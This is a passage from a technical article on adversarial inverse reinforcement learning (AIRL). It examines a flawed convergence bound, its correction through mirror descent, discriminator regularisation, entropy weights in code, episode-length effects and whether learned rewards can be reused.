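A standard adversarial update would maximise E_π[ℓ] alone. AIRL also penalises the new policy for choosing actions differently from the old one. When the two policies are the same (π = π̃), the penalty is zero and J equals minus the reverse KL divergence.

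### The claimed guarantee

Arenz and Neumann write the negative reverse KL as J plus a leftover term. This term is an average KL divergence, so it can't be negative. It compares how the two policies arrive at the same state-action pair. If this is right, J never exceeds the negative reverse KL and equals it at the old policy.

Their Lemma 1 follows directly. If J(π) is greater than J(π̃), then π has a lower reverse KL to the expert than π̃. The reasoning is the same as in expectation-maximisation, which fits statistical models by alternately tightening a bound and maximising it. In AIRL, retraining the discriminator would tighten the bound and updating the policy would raise it.

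Theorem 1 concerns the whole sequence of updates. If the density ratio is exact, the reverse KL falls every round, by the lemma. It can't fall below zero, so its values converge. At the limit, no small change to the policy can improve J, and J has the same gradient there as the negative reverse KL. Arenz and Neumann conclude that AIRL converges to a stationary point of the reverse KL, even without the small policy steps that proofs for adversarial methods require.

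Arenz and Neumann call the framework non-adversarial imitation learning (NAIL) because it has no saddle point, unlike a GAN, where one network maximises the expression that the other minimises. The discriminator in NAIL only estimates a density ratio, and the policy is then trained on an ordinary entropy-regularised problem with a fixed reward. The framework also covers demonstrations that record only part of what happened, such as the position of a person's hand. They prove that AIRL is an instance of NAIL, though they concede that the difference from adversarial methods may be hard to demonstrate in practice.

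### Checking the sign of the bound

The identity behind the gradient result also gives an exact formula for J. It was

KL(ρ_π || ρ_E) = −E_π[ℓ] + KL(ρ_π || ρ_π̃)

The last term splits into a state part, KL(ρ_π(s) || ρ_π̃(s)), and an action part, which J already subtracts. Substituting into J leaves

J(π) = −KL(ρ_π || ρ_E) + KL(ρ_π(s) || ρ_π̃(s))

The KL between state distributions can't be negative, so J is an upper bound on the negative reverse KL. Maximising J therefore lowers −J, which is a lower bound on the reverse KL, and the reverse KL itself can still rise. AIRL's update penalises changes in actions but not the changes in states that result from them.

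Arenz and Neumann's derivation has an error between equations 21 and 22. Equation 21 is correct. Its penalty is the KL divergence from π to π̃ over whole trajectories, which is 1/(1 − γ) times the average divergence per step, as shown in the first section. The next line uses the average per step but omits this factor, so J's penalty is too small by a factor of 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. The proofs of the lemma and the theorem both start from the version without the factor. The copy of the paper on their Darmstadt institute's website has the same error.

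The mistake is harmless if the policy can't affect the state distribution. In a one-step problem, where the agent sees a state, acts once and stops, the state term is zero and J equals the negative reverse KL. The same is true of the left-right example, which has many steps but only one state. In that example, J is −0.131 at the old policy and reaches its maximum of zero when the policy matches the expert, so a single full update is enough to recover the expert policy.

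### Overshooting in the fork example

In the fork, the expert picks a with probability 0.75 and the learner starts at 0.5. The soft-optimal policy for f\* picks a with probability 27/28, as derived in the likelihood account. AIRL's policy update, run to completion, moves the learner to this policy.

At 27/28, the average of ℓ is 0.366 and the average action penalty is 0.180, so J is 0.187, up from −0.144 before the update. A lower bound on minus a KL divergence cannot be positive, so J is not such a bound here. The reverse KL has also risen, from 0.144 to 0.173. The update therefore improves J but moves the policy away from the expert, which contradicts Lemma 1.

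Later rounds are worse. The table retrains the discriminator to its optimum after each full policy update:

| Round | Odds of a before | Odds of a after | J before | J after | Reverse KL before | Reverse KL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27 | −0.144 | 0.187 | 0.144 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 27 | 1/27 | −0.173 | 0.847 | 0.173 | 1.193 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 19,683 | −1.193 | 1.934 | 1.193 | 0.287 |

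The expert's odds are 3. To repeat the calculation, let o be the old policy's odds. The optimal f_θ gives action a an advantage of log 3 at s0 and log(3/o) at every later step. With γ = 2/3, the later steps have a total discounted weight of 2, so the new odds are 3 × (3/o)² = 27/o².

Each round multiplies the difference between the learner's log odds and the expert's by −2. The reverse KL falls in the third round only because the learner now favours a, the action the expert chooses more often. From then on the learner alternates between almost always choosing a, with a reverse KL near 0.288, and almost always choosing b, with a reverse KL near 1.386.

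For other discount factors, the multiplier in the fork is −γ/(1 − γ), which is −99 when γ = 0.99. Full updates converge if γ is below ½, alternate between the same two policies forever if γ is ½, and diverge if γ is above ½.

The fork is an extreme case, because its one choice fixes the state for the rest of the episode. As a rough rule that also applies to other problems, a full update near the expert reverses a small deviation and multiplies it by the ratio of the state part to the action part of the KL divergence that the deviation causes. If the effects of mistakes fade quickly, the ratio is below 1 and AIRL converges. If a small bias in the actions leads the agent to quite different states, the ratio can be large, up to a limit of γ/(1 − γ).

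This doesn't mean that AIRL must diverge in practice, because optimisers such as TRPO usually stop well short of the maximum. But in that case the small steps, rather than the bound, prevent divergence.

### A penalty that restores the bound

Putting the lost factor back gives a different objective:

B(π) = E_π[ℓ] − (1/(1 − γ)) × the average, over s drawn from ρ_π, of KL(π(·|s) || π̃(·|s))

The penalty is now the KL divergence between the new and old policies over trajectories. A divergence over trajectories is never smaller than the same divergence over state-action pairs, so B can't exceed the negative reverse KL. The two are equal at the old policy. Lemma 1 holds for B by Arenz and Neumann's argument.

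In the fork, B equals the negative reverse KL at every p, because the final state-action pair determines which way the agent went. At p = 27/28, the penalty is 0.539 instead of 0.180, so B is 0.366 − 0.539 = −0.173, which is the negative reverse KL. Maximising B moves the learner's p from 0.5 to 0.75 in one round. The weight 1/(1 − γ) is the smallest that works in every problem, because any smaller weight would put the objective above the negative reverse KL in the fork.

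The corrected bound gives a test for whether an update lowers the reverse KL. With an accurate discriminator, it does if the gain in the average logit exceeds 1/(1 − γ) times the average per-step KL from the old policy. An update that fails the test may still lower the reverse KL.

The corrected bound, B, makes learning slower. In the left-right example, with γ = 0.9, maximising J moves the learner's probability of choosing left from 0.75 to the expert's 0.5. Maximising B moves it only to 0.729, because B's heavier penalty allows for a change in the states visited, which can't happen in this example. In general, B permits only small steps when γ is close to 1, whereas the main advantage Arenz and Neumann claimed was convergence without small steps.

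### Large updates in practice

Arenz and Neumann's experiments do use very large updates. They derive an offline algorithm, O-NAIL, which learns from recorded demonstrations without acting in the environment. It first estimates Q(s,a), the expected discounted sum of the log density ratio under the old policy. They prove that adding log π̃ to this function gives the soft action value for the reward f\*, so the policy update in each state has a closed form:

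new π(a|s) is proportional to π̃(a|s) exp Q(s,a)

Experiments on four simulated robots compared O-NAIL with ValueDice, an adversarial method that estimates the same kind of Q-function but has to solve a saddle-point problem. They used up to 50 demonstrations and ten trials per setting. On the HalfCheetah robot, O-NAIL worked best with 10,000 policy steps for every 1,000 Q-function steps, while ValueDice worked best with one policy step for every five Q-function steps.

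O-NAIL appeared to do better overall, but Arenz and Neumann say they did not aim to show a practical advantage. They started both methods from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. With the same settings but a random start, O-NAIL failed to learn, which they attribute to density ratios between distributions that barely overlap. The experiments measured returns, not the reverse KL, so they can't show whether each large update reduced that divergence. But they show that large updates can work on real control problems when the policy starts near the expert, which fits the rough rule above if the robots recover quickly from small errors.

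### Policy updates as mirror descent

Both J and B belong to a well-studied family of optimisation methods. Mirror descent minimises a function by repeatedly minimising its linear approximation at the current point plus a penalty for moving away from that point. The penalty is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent, weighted by 1/η, where η is the step size.

The reverse KL is a convex function of the state-action distribution, and the attainable distributions form a convex set. Minimising it is therefore a case of concave utility reinforcement learning, where the objective may be nonlinear in that distribution (*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, 2026). The gradient of the reverse KL at the old policy is −ℓ plus a constant, so the linear approximation of the reverse KL there is −E_π[ℓ] plus a constant.

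In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) prove that the average policy KL, weighted by how often the new policy visits each state, is the Bregman divergence generated by the negative conditional entropy, Σ ρ(s,a) log π(a|s). This was not obvious, because the weights depend on the new policy. *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* (2023) uses the same kind of penalty, generated by a function whose gradient is log π.

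So a full AIRL policy update is one step of mirror descent on the reverse KL with η = 1, and the corrected bound reduces the step size to 1 − γ. *Policy as Data* (2026) explains that with a KL penalty in each state, mirror descent updates the policy's logits (the unnormalised log probabilities of its actions), and a softmax turns them back into probabilities. In the fork, AIRL adds log 27 to the log odds of a, and the corrected update adds a third of that, log 3.

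Neu and colleagues also show that an exact version of TRPO converges to the optimal policy, but that result doesn't carry over to AIRL. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is fixed, so the objective is linear in the state-action distribution. Its linear approximation is therefore exact everywhere, and a large step can't overshoot. AIRL's reward is a linear approximation to a curved objective, and it becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

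One could instead penalise the change in the whole state-action distribution, KL(ρ_π || ρ_π̃), as the older algorithm relative entropy policy search does. Neu and colleagues classify that algorithm as mirror descent with a different Bregman divergence. With this penalty and η = 1, the objective is exactly the negative reverse KL, so one full update would reach the expert in any problem. However, the penalty is hard to compute because it depends on how often the new policy visits each state, which AIRL does not have to estimate.

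Mirror descent also supplies the convergence rate that the original theorem was after. Suppose the discriminator is optimal, the policy can take any form, and each round maximises B exactly. Let C(π) be the average, over the expert's states, of KL(π_E(·|s) || π(·|s)). Then:

1. Since π maximises B and the penalty is a Bregman divergence, B(π) is at least B(π_E) + C(π)/(1 − γ).
2. B(π_E) equals KL(ρ_E || ρ_π̃) − C(π̃)/(1 − γ). The forward KL over pairs is at least its action part, C(π̃).
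3. B(π) lies below minus a KL divergence, so it is at most zero.

Together these give C(π) ≤ γ C(π̃). The forward KL over trajectories is C divided by 1 − γ, so each round also multiplies it by at most γ, and the demonstrations become more likely under the policy. With γ = 0.99, the divergence at least halves in about 69 rounds.

The original theorem also has a smaller gap, which is not due to the lost factor. It allows any improvement in the policy's objective, so the improvements can keep shrinking and the policy can stall before it reaches a stationary point. Exact maximisation rules this out.

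Arenz and Neumann leave open whether their bound extends beyond the reverse KL. Viewed as mirror descent, the bound extends to any divergence that is convex in the state-action distribution and curves no faster than some multiple of the penalty. Jeon and colleagues show that other entropies also lead to Bregman divergences between state-action distributions, provided the resulting function is strictly convex, which widens the choice of penalties.

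### Mirror descent AIRL

A method with a similar name addresses a different weakness. Han, Kim and colleagues, in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented at NeurIPS 2022, start from the observation that a learner never has the expert's policy, only a changing and noisy estimate of it. Their algorithm, MD-AIRL, therefore moves only part of the way towards the current estimate. In each state, the next target policy minimises

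η × the divergence from the estimated expert + (1 − η) × the divergence from the current policy

When the divergence is KL, the target's log probabilities are a weighted average of the other two policies' log probabilities, up to normalisation. A step size of 1 makes the target equal to the estimate, and smaller steps average out the estimate's noise.

Their convergence theorems depend on the step sizes. If the estimates stay noisy, the step sizes must shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. Steps of 4/(t + 1) then give an error of order 1/T after T rounds. If the expert is exactly attainable and the noise vanishes, a constant step size gives geometric convergence. The theorems assume bounded divergences and a smooth penalty, which for KL means keeping action probabilities away from zero.

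These results cover the interpolation between policies in each state, but the practical algorithm adds another term. A separate discriminator learns the log state ratio, log ρ_E(s) − log ρ_π(s), and the policy's reward is this ratio plus λ times the interpolated reward. Han and colleagues interpret the extra term as minimising the reverse KL between state distributions. This interpretation is correct at the old policy, but the ratio is fixed during an update and becomes out of date as the policy changes, as in AIRL.

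In the fork example, with exact estimates and full policy updates, MD-AIRL turns the deviation d into (1 − η − 2/λ)d. Setting η = 1 and λ = 1 gives −2d, which is AIRL. Making η very small with λ still at 1 gives roughly −d, so the learner jumps back and forth across the expert's policy without getting closer. Raising λ to 2 gives −ηd, which converges for any η below 1. Shrinking the step size η, which the theorems control, therefore doesn't stop the overshooting here, but raising λ does, because it gives the penalty on changed actions more weight relative to the state ratio.

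MD-AIRL scored higher than Jeon and colleagues' regularised version of AIRL in 30 of 32 combinations of robot, penalty and number of demonstrations. With KL-type penalties and heavy noise in the demonstrations, it averaged 3,253 on Walker2d, compared with 2,451 for the regularised AIRL, though both scores varied by about 1,400. It also came closer to the expert on average in choice problems with no states. These problems have no state ratio, so that gain must come from handling noisy estimates and not from a better bound.

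### Convergence guarantees for related algorithms

Recent theory gives firmer guarantees for adversarial imitation, but for other algorithms and measures of success. Most of these results bound the imitation gap, the difference between the expert's and the learner's expected return. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) measures the largest such gap over a class of possible rewards. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) splits the gap into the error in estimating the true gap from the learned rewards and the learner's shortfall from the expert under those rewards.

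A small reverse KL implies a small gap in return for any bounded reward, but a small gap does not imply a small reverse KL. If the expert never chooses b and the learner chooses it once in a million episodes, their returns are almost identical but the reverse KL is infinite. A guarantee on returns therefore does not show whether an algorithm minimises the reverse KL.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove the fastest rate of this kind for learning from both demonstrations and new experience. Their objective is the difference between the expert's and the learner's regularised returns, minus a quadratic penalty on the reward. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy. With N expert trajectories and K episodes of new experience, the gap to the solution of this regularised game shrinks as 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors.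 To reach an error of ε, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε trajectories and 1/ε episodes, while earlier methods with similarly general assumptions needed 1/ε² of each.

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm differs from AIRL in ways that matter for the proof. Its quadratic penalty gives the reward player a curved objective, which limits the effect of sampling errors. It updates the reward by mirror descent after each episode instead of training it to completion. Its KL penalty is measured against a fixed policy, whereas AIRL's is measured against the previous policy and disappears at convergence. It also returns a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random for each episode, not the latest policy.

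Averaging alone wouldn't solve AIRL's problem in the fork. With full updates, the policy alternates between choosing a nearly always and choosing b nearly always, so a mixture of the resulting policies would choose a about half the time, as the learner did at the start.

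## What is optimised when the discriminator is restricted or imperfect

The results so far assume a discriminator whose logit is exactly log ρ_E − log ρ_π. Real discriminators are small networks that learn from a few demonstrations, often against old policy samples. To see what the policy then optimises, take any logit ℓ_θ and define an implied expert distribution, up to normalisation:

ρ̂(s,a) = ρ_π̃(s,a) exp ℓ_θ(s,a)

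The logit ℓ_θ would be the exact log ratio if the expert's distribution were ρ̂. By the gradient argument for the reverse KL, a small policy step therefore reduces the reverse KL between the policy's distribution and ρ̂, rather than ρ_E. Most of the departures below change ρ̂. The exceptions are differences in the entropy term and in episode length, which add something else to the objective.

### A restricted learned function

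Training fits f_θ by logistic loss within the functions its network can represent. Subtracting the lowest loss that any function could reach leaves, per sample,

the average of KL(D\*(s,a) || D_θ(s,a)) over an equal mixture of expert and policy pairs

Each KL here compares two probabilities of the label "expert". The result is a projection of f\* onto the available functions, with errors measured in probabilities rather than logits. Fitting a logit of 3 where the right value is 0 gives a KL of 0.855, but fitting −5 where the right value is −8 gives only 0.005. AIRL's reward is wrong by 3 in both cases, so it is least reliable for pairs that are easy to classify.

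Under some restrictions, the policy still reduces a known divergence. For example, a plain classifier that sees only states learns the exact ratio of expert to policy state densities, so the policy reduces the reverse KL between the state distributions. AIRL's discriminator is more sensitive to restrictions because f_θ has to cancel the −log π term in the logit. If f_θ can't represent log π_E, the logit stays non-zero even when the policy matches the expert, and the reward moves the policy away from the expert again.

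This can happen in the final version of AIRL, which sets f_θ = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), a state-only reward g plus a shaping term h. Suppose the fork is slippery, so that a leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with 0.2, while b does the reverse. The learner already matches the expert and picks a with probability 0.75. The exact f_θ at s0 is log 0.75 after a and log 0.25 after b, whatever state follows, because expert and policy share the transition probabilities and these cancel in the ratio. But the restricted function doesn't see the action. It can only give one value to every move into A and another to every move into B:

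| Action, next state | Exact f\* | Best restricted f_θ | Resulting logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, A | −0.288 | −0.366 | −0.078 |
| a, B | −0.288 | −0.919 | −0.632 |
| b, A | −1.386 | −0.366 | 1.020 |
| b, B | −1.386 | −0.919 | 0.467 |

All four logits should be zero. Instead the average reward is −0.189 for a and 0.578 for b, and a full policy update would lower the probability of a from 0.75 to 0.58.

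Fu and colleagues suggest viewing this f_θ in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage that is correct on average over next states. Such a function exists here, with a gap of 1.83 between moves into A and moves into B, since (0.8 − 0.2) × 1.83 = log 3. The classifier instead learns a gap of 0.55, because logistic loss fits individual transitions and not their average. The conflict disappears if g can depend on the action, or if transitions are deterministic and the agent's action can be inferred from the next state.

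In Fu and colleagues' imitation benchmarks, the state-only restriction lowered AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892 on the two-legged runner and from 1,239 to 1,089 on the ant. The simulator's physics is deterministic, so random transitions probably don't explain these drops. Their reward term was also only a linear function, which may have been the tighter restriction.

### Finite demonstrations

With four demonstrations of the original fork, there is a 32 per cent chance (0.75⁴) that none contains b. If none does, the reverse KL to the demonstrated distribution is infinite for any policy that ever picks b. The problem is worse on a simulated robot, because states and actions are continuous and the policy practically never repeats a demonstrated state-action pair exactly. An unrestricted classifier could then separate the policy's pairs from the demonstrated ones perfectly, pushing its logits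 towards plus and minus infinity. The reward stays finite only because the classifier is limited in some way, and that limit largely determines what the policy optimises.

When the slope of the discriminator's logit is capped, the estimated divergence depends on how far apart the expert's and the policy's data lie. Spectral normalisation imposes such a cap by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value. A gradient penalty, which adds a term to the loss when the slope differs from a target, has a similar but softer effect. Suppose the maximum slope is 1, all the expert's data lie at 0 on a line, and all the policy's data lie at 1. The best logits are +0.5 and −0.5, so the estimated reverse KL is 0.5. If the policy's data move to 3, the estimate rises to 1.5. The true divergence is infinite in both cases, but the capped estimate falls as the policy's data move towards the expert's,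 so it can still guide training.

As the slope cap K shrinks, the classifier's objective approaches a constant plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A heavily regularised "reverse KL" method is therefore closer to a Wasserstein method. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) replaces the logistic loss with a Wasserstein loss and uses a gradient penalty with a weight of 10 and a target slope of 1.

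When the policy matches the expert, the exact logit is flat, but a penalty with a target slope of 1 still pushes the learned logit towards some slope, so the reward isn't flat either. A target of 0 avoids this. In AIRL, capping the slope of only f_θ's network causes a further problem. The log probability of a Gaussian policy with standard deviation 0.1 has slope 10 at one standard deviation from its mean, and f_θ can't cancel this if its slope is at most 1.

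Early stopping has a different effect. Start with every logit at zero and take one small gradient step on a table of logits. Each logit becomes proportional to

ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)

This is a difference of densities, whereas full training would give the log of their ratio. A small policy step then reduces the sum of squared differences between the two distributions. In the original fork, a fully trained classifier gives action a at s0 and state A the same logit, 0.405. After one small classifier step, A's logit is twice that of action a, only because both the expert and the policy visit A more. A neural network also spreads each difference over similar pairs. Pairs that both the expert and the policy rarely visit contribute almost nothing, so early stopping avoids infinite rewards but can miss rare, serious mistakes.

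Stopping the discriminator early can also make imitation look better than it is. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a tabletop ball game, froze GAIL's discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's samples exceeded 0.75. Training was stable, with a loss near 0.68 and accuracy of 55–60 per cent, but the resulting play was poor. If the discriminator had been optimal, that loss would have implied a Jensen-Shannon divergence of log 2 − 0.68 ≈ 0.013. More likely, the discriminator stopped training before it had learned to detect all the differences it could. It had still learned something useful, because its logit fell steadily as the player moved away from the ball.

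We can calculate exactly how clipping the logit changes the objective. Suppose the reward r is any non-decreasing function of the log ratio, log u, and define φ by uφ'(u) − φ(u) = r(log u). Differentiating gives φ''(u) = r'(log u)/u², which is never negative, so φ is convex and the reward follows the gradient of an f-divergence. If AIRL's reward is clipped at ±10, this divergence agrees with the reverse KL for moderate ratios but imposes a penalty of at most 10 per unit of probability the policy places on pairs the expert never visits.

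Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, show why a limit of this kind is necessary. When they ran Ke and colleagues' method with the standard output functions for forward and reverse KL, the policy gradients exploded and the program failed in every environment. They attribute Ghasemipour and colleagues' success with the same divergences to logit clipping, which in effect clips the reward.

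### How much regularisation matters

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices. They used ten tasks, covering five simulated walking or running robots and a five-fingered hand that opens doors, hammers nails or turns a pen. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and they kept every twentieth step. They sampled settings at random, discarded clearly bad options after a first sweep of 120,000 agents, and based most conclusions on a second sweep of 250,000. Their main score is the 95th percentile of average performance during training, roughly what someone would get by trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. This design guards well against the uneven tuning that weakens many comparisons of rewards.

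Regularising the discriminator helped little or not at all on the four easiest robots. It helped more on the humanoid and the hand tasks, where spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay came close. Dropout and weight decay are generic methods against overfitting, with no particular connection to any divergence. Without a regulariser inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that slow learning acts as a regulariser, which is consistent with the early-stopping calculation.

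Such different limits on the discriminator have succeeded that preventing perfect classification seems to matter more than preserving an exact divergence. The objective has also changed in finite-sample theory. Zhou and colleagues obtain their fast rates for a regularised criterion, without assuming a deterministic expert, and stress that this criterion differs from the one in earlier lower bounds.

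### Replay buffers

Many implementations train the discriminator on stored samples from earlier policies as well as the current one. If ρ_B is the average state-action distribution of the stored samples, the best plain classifier has logit log ρ_E − log ρ_B. Averaging it over a new policy gives

E_π[ℓ] = −KL(ρ_π || ρ_E) + KL(ρ_π || ρ_B)

The policy still earns reward for approaching the expert, but also for differing from its own past behaviour. This second term has zero gradient at the current policy when the discriminator is trained on fresh samples, but usually not when it is trained on a buffer of older ones.

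Suppose that in the fork the buffer holds equal numbers of samples from two policies, which pick a with probability p = 0.5 and p = 0.7, so its average is 0.6. The current policy is the one at 0.7. The average reward rises with p at a rate of log 2 = 0.693, while minus the reverse KL rises at only 0.251. At p = 0.75, where the policy matches the expert, the average reward still rises at 0.693, so the policy overshoots. The overshoot is temporary if the buffer fills with newer samples.

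A buffer can also stabilise training, in the sense that the mixture of past policies converges. Suppose the buffer keeps equal numbers of samples from every past policy, and each update fully maximises the frozen reward. The buffer's mixture then moves a small step towards the new policy each round, and the steps shrink as the buffer grows. This is the Frank-Wolfe method for minimising a convex function, applied to KL(ρ_B || ρ_E). In the fork, individual policies jump between always a and always b, but the mixture settles at 0.75. Averaging the policies from full AIRL updates did not have this effect, because each discriminator was trained against only the latest policy. The convergence guarantee applies to the mixture, but practitioners normally keep the last policy.

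Orsini and colleagues got the best results by drawing the policy's samples from as large a buffer as possible. They also found that subtracting log π from the logit, as in AIRL's published discriminator, significantly hurt performance, mainly with soft actor-critic, which learns from old samples. A likely reason is that old samples add a term to f\* that changes with every policy update. The shaping term made little difference. Orsini and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues introduced the subtraction and the shaping term to obtain a reusable reward, but these experiments did not test whether the reward could be reused.

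### The entropy term in code

In the published AIRL algorithm, the policy's reward is f_θ − log π. The open-source Python library imitation uses f_θ − log π as the discriminator's logit but rewards the policy with f_θ alone, so the missing −log π has to come from the reinforcement learning algorithm's entropy bonus. The example in imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* trains the policy with PPO, a simpler relative of TRPO, and sets that bonus to zero. For GAIL, imitation does use the published reward, −log(1 − D), which it computes from the classifier's logit L as −log sigmoid(−L).

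Let c be the total weight on entropy, counting both the −log π in the reward and any bonus in the optimiser. With an optimal discriminator, f\* equals ℓ + log π̃. The average of ℓ supplies the gradient of minus the reverse KL. The average of log π̃ has the same gradient at the old policy as minus the entropy H(π), averaged over the states the policy visits. Adding the bonus cH(π) gives the overall direction of a small step:

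the gradient of −KL(ρ_π || ρ_E) + (c − 1)H(π)

The table shows where small steps come to rest when the expert picks one of two actions with probability 0.75:

| Entropy weight c | Typical source | Quantity reduced | One-state problem | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | f_θ, no bonus | Reverse KL + entropy | 1.000 | 0.839 |
| 1 | f_θ − log π, no bonus; or f_θ with bonus 1 | Reverse KL | 0.750 | 0.750 |
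| 2 | f_θ − log π with bonus 1 | Reverse KL − entropy | 0.634 | 0.695 |

With one state, the resting policy is proportional to π_E raised to the power 1/c, so at c = 0 it always takes the expert's most probable action. The policy in the fork is less extreme because the state ratio in f\* penalises visiting A too often.

Without the bonus, the library's AIRL therefore reduces the reverse KL plus the policy's entropy. Benchmarks may not reveal the difference because they measure returns, and a policy that takes its most likely action often gets a higher return than one that samples. The learned function also changes. At equilibrium in the fork with c = 0, the optimal f_θ is −0.112 at A and 0.438 at B, whereas both would be zero if the policy matched the expert.

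It is unclear which value of c the original experiments used, because Fu and colleagues applied an entropy weight of 0.1 in the robot tasks to every method they compared, including GAIL, whose reward has no −log π term. If the 0.1 was added to the entropy term already in AIRL's reward, c was 1.1, and the one-state policy would settle at 0.73. If it replaced the −log π term, c was 0.1, and the policy would be almost deterministic.

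Other details also change c. Dividing f_θ by 5 before training the policy has the same effect as multiplying the bonus by 5. The version of soft actor-critic that Orsini and colleagues used adjusts its bonus automatically to keep entropy above a chosen minimum, so c changes during training. A claim that an implementation "minimises the reverse KL" is incomplete without the value of c.

### Episodes of varying length

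A constant k in the reward adds k times the expected discounted number of steps to the expected return, which matters when an agent can end an episode early. With γ = 0.99, an episode of 100 steps has a discounted length of 63.4 and one of 1,000 steps has 100.0. When D is ½ everywhere, GAIL's reward of log 2 per step totals 43.9 for the short episode and 69.3 for the long one, though the discriminator can't distinguish either from the expert's. The reward log D is negative, so it favours stopping early. AIRL's reward is zero when D is ½, but its average is negative before D reaches that value.

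Constants can enter the reward by accident. For instance, Arenz and Neumann describe a shift caused by unequal class sizes. Training on twice as many expert pairs as policy pairs adds log 2 to AIRL's reward at every step.

Kostrikov and colleagues addressed the problem in 2018 with Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an adversarial imitation method that learns from stored samples. As Orsini and colleagues describe it, when an episode ends, the program sends the agent to an absorbing state, marked by an extra input bit, and adds a transition from that state to itself. It extends the demonstrations in the same way. Every episode then formally continues for ever, so adding a constant to the reward changes every episode's total by the same amount. The discriminator also compares how often the expert and the policy occupy the absorbing state, which rewards the policy for ending episodes about as early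 as the expert does.

Episode length varied in five of Orsini and colleagues' ten tasks, and in all five, better behaviour went with longer episodes. There, GAIL's always-positive reward performed much better than the other rewards without an absorbing state, but the advantage disappeared when one was added. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the learning had come from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation.

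The imitation library's documentation takes a stricter view, citing an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations. It argues that absorbing states only let every algorithm exploit the information in an episode's ending equally well. In CartPole, where an episode ends when a balanced pole falls, a learner needs to know only whether reward is positive or negative. The library therefore raises an error by default if AIRL or GAIL is given episodes of different lengths.

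Chirra and colleagues let episode length vary in their miniature Atari games because fixing it made performance significantly worse. Their robot episodes all lasted 1,000 steps, so a constant term in the reward can't explain the differences between methods on the robot tasks.

### Choosing a reward for an imperfect discriminator

With the absorbing state in place, Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's reward did best on every task whose demonstrations came from a trained policy. With human demonstrations, GAIL's −log(1 − D) did better. They suggest this is because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, whereas the reverse KL is infinite if the policy visits anything the expert never does. The agent probably could not match the human demonstrations exactly, because people paused to think and ended an attempt when they considered it finished, while the agent had to act for exactly 200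 steps. On the door task, the discriminator worked better without the human's actions as input.

The explanation is plausible, but a real classifier never outputs an infinite ratio. GAIL's reward may also simply be less sensitive to classifier errors, because it is nearly flat for pairs that the classifier confidently labels as non-expert. A fitted log ratio is least reliable for those pairs. Human demonstrations were available for only two tasks, and Orsini and colleagues decline to draw general conclusions from them.

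Chirra and colleagues searched for a reward by trial instead of deriving one from a divergence. A large language model combined existing formulas, starting from log D and the rewards of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL. They then trained a policy with each candidate and kept the candidates whose trained policies were closest to the demonstrations in Wasserstein distance. They searched on one miniature Atari game and tested on two others and five robots, where the resulting reward beat all four starting formulas overall. The search did not require a convex generator function, so the reward it found lacks the usual convergence guarantees.

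Another response is to avoid adversarial training. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of algorithms in one common setup and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods. Chirra and colleagues, reviewing later benchmarks, report that non-adversarial methods have a mixed record and that adversarial variants often do as well or better.

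## What the learned reward means and whether it can be reused

AIRL's main supposed advantage over GAIL is that it learns a reward people can reuse to train another policy, perhaps for a different robot. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Ni and colleagues list AIRL among the methods whose learned reward can't train a new policy from scratch, but in a table in the same paper they credit it with recovering a reward. These statements can both be true, because papers use "the reward" for several different functions.

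### Three functions called the reward

- The logit, f_θ − log π, is the signal that trains the policy.
- The learned function, f_θ, is the trainable part of the logit.
- The state-only reward, g, is one part of f_θ in AIRL's final version, where f_θ = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) and h is a learned shaping term.

At convergence the discriminator's logit is zero everywhere. If a new policy is trained with that logit as a fixed reward, plus an entropy bonus, it chooses actions at random.

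The learned function f_θ is more informative, since at convergence it equals log π_E, the expert's soft advantage. The soft-optimal policy for log π_E is π_E under any dynamics, because the proof in the first section doesn't use the transition probabilities. Training a new policy on log π_E therefore reproduces the expert's old action probabilities, even if the actions now have different effects. This is useful in the original environment, but after the dynamics change, it gives the same result as running the old policy and takes more computation.

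The fork example makes the difference concrete. Suppose the expert's true reward is 0.549 for each step in A and zero elsewhere. With γ = 2/3, the later steps have a total weight of 2, so choosing a is worth 2 × 0.549 = log 3 more than choosing b, and the soft-optimal policy picks a with probability 0.75, as the expert does. Now swap the actions, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. The table gives the probability that a newly trained policy ends up in A, with an entropy weight of 1:

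| Function used as the reward | Original fork | Swapped fork |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Logit, saved at convergence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| f_θ, saved as a table of states and actions | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| f_θ, computed from the state and the actual next state | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| g alone | 0.75 | 0.75 |

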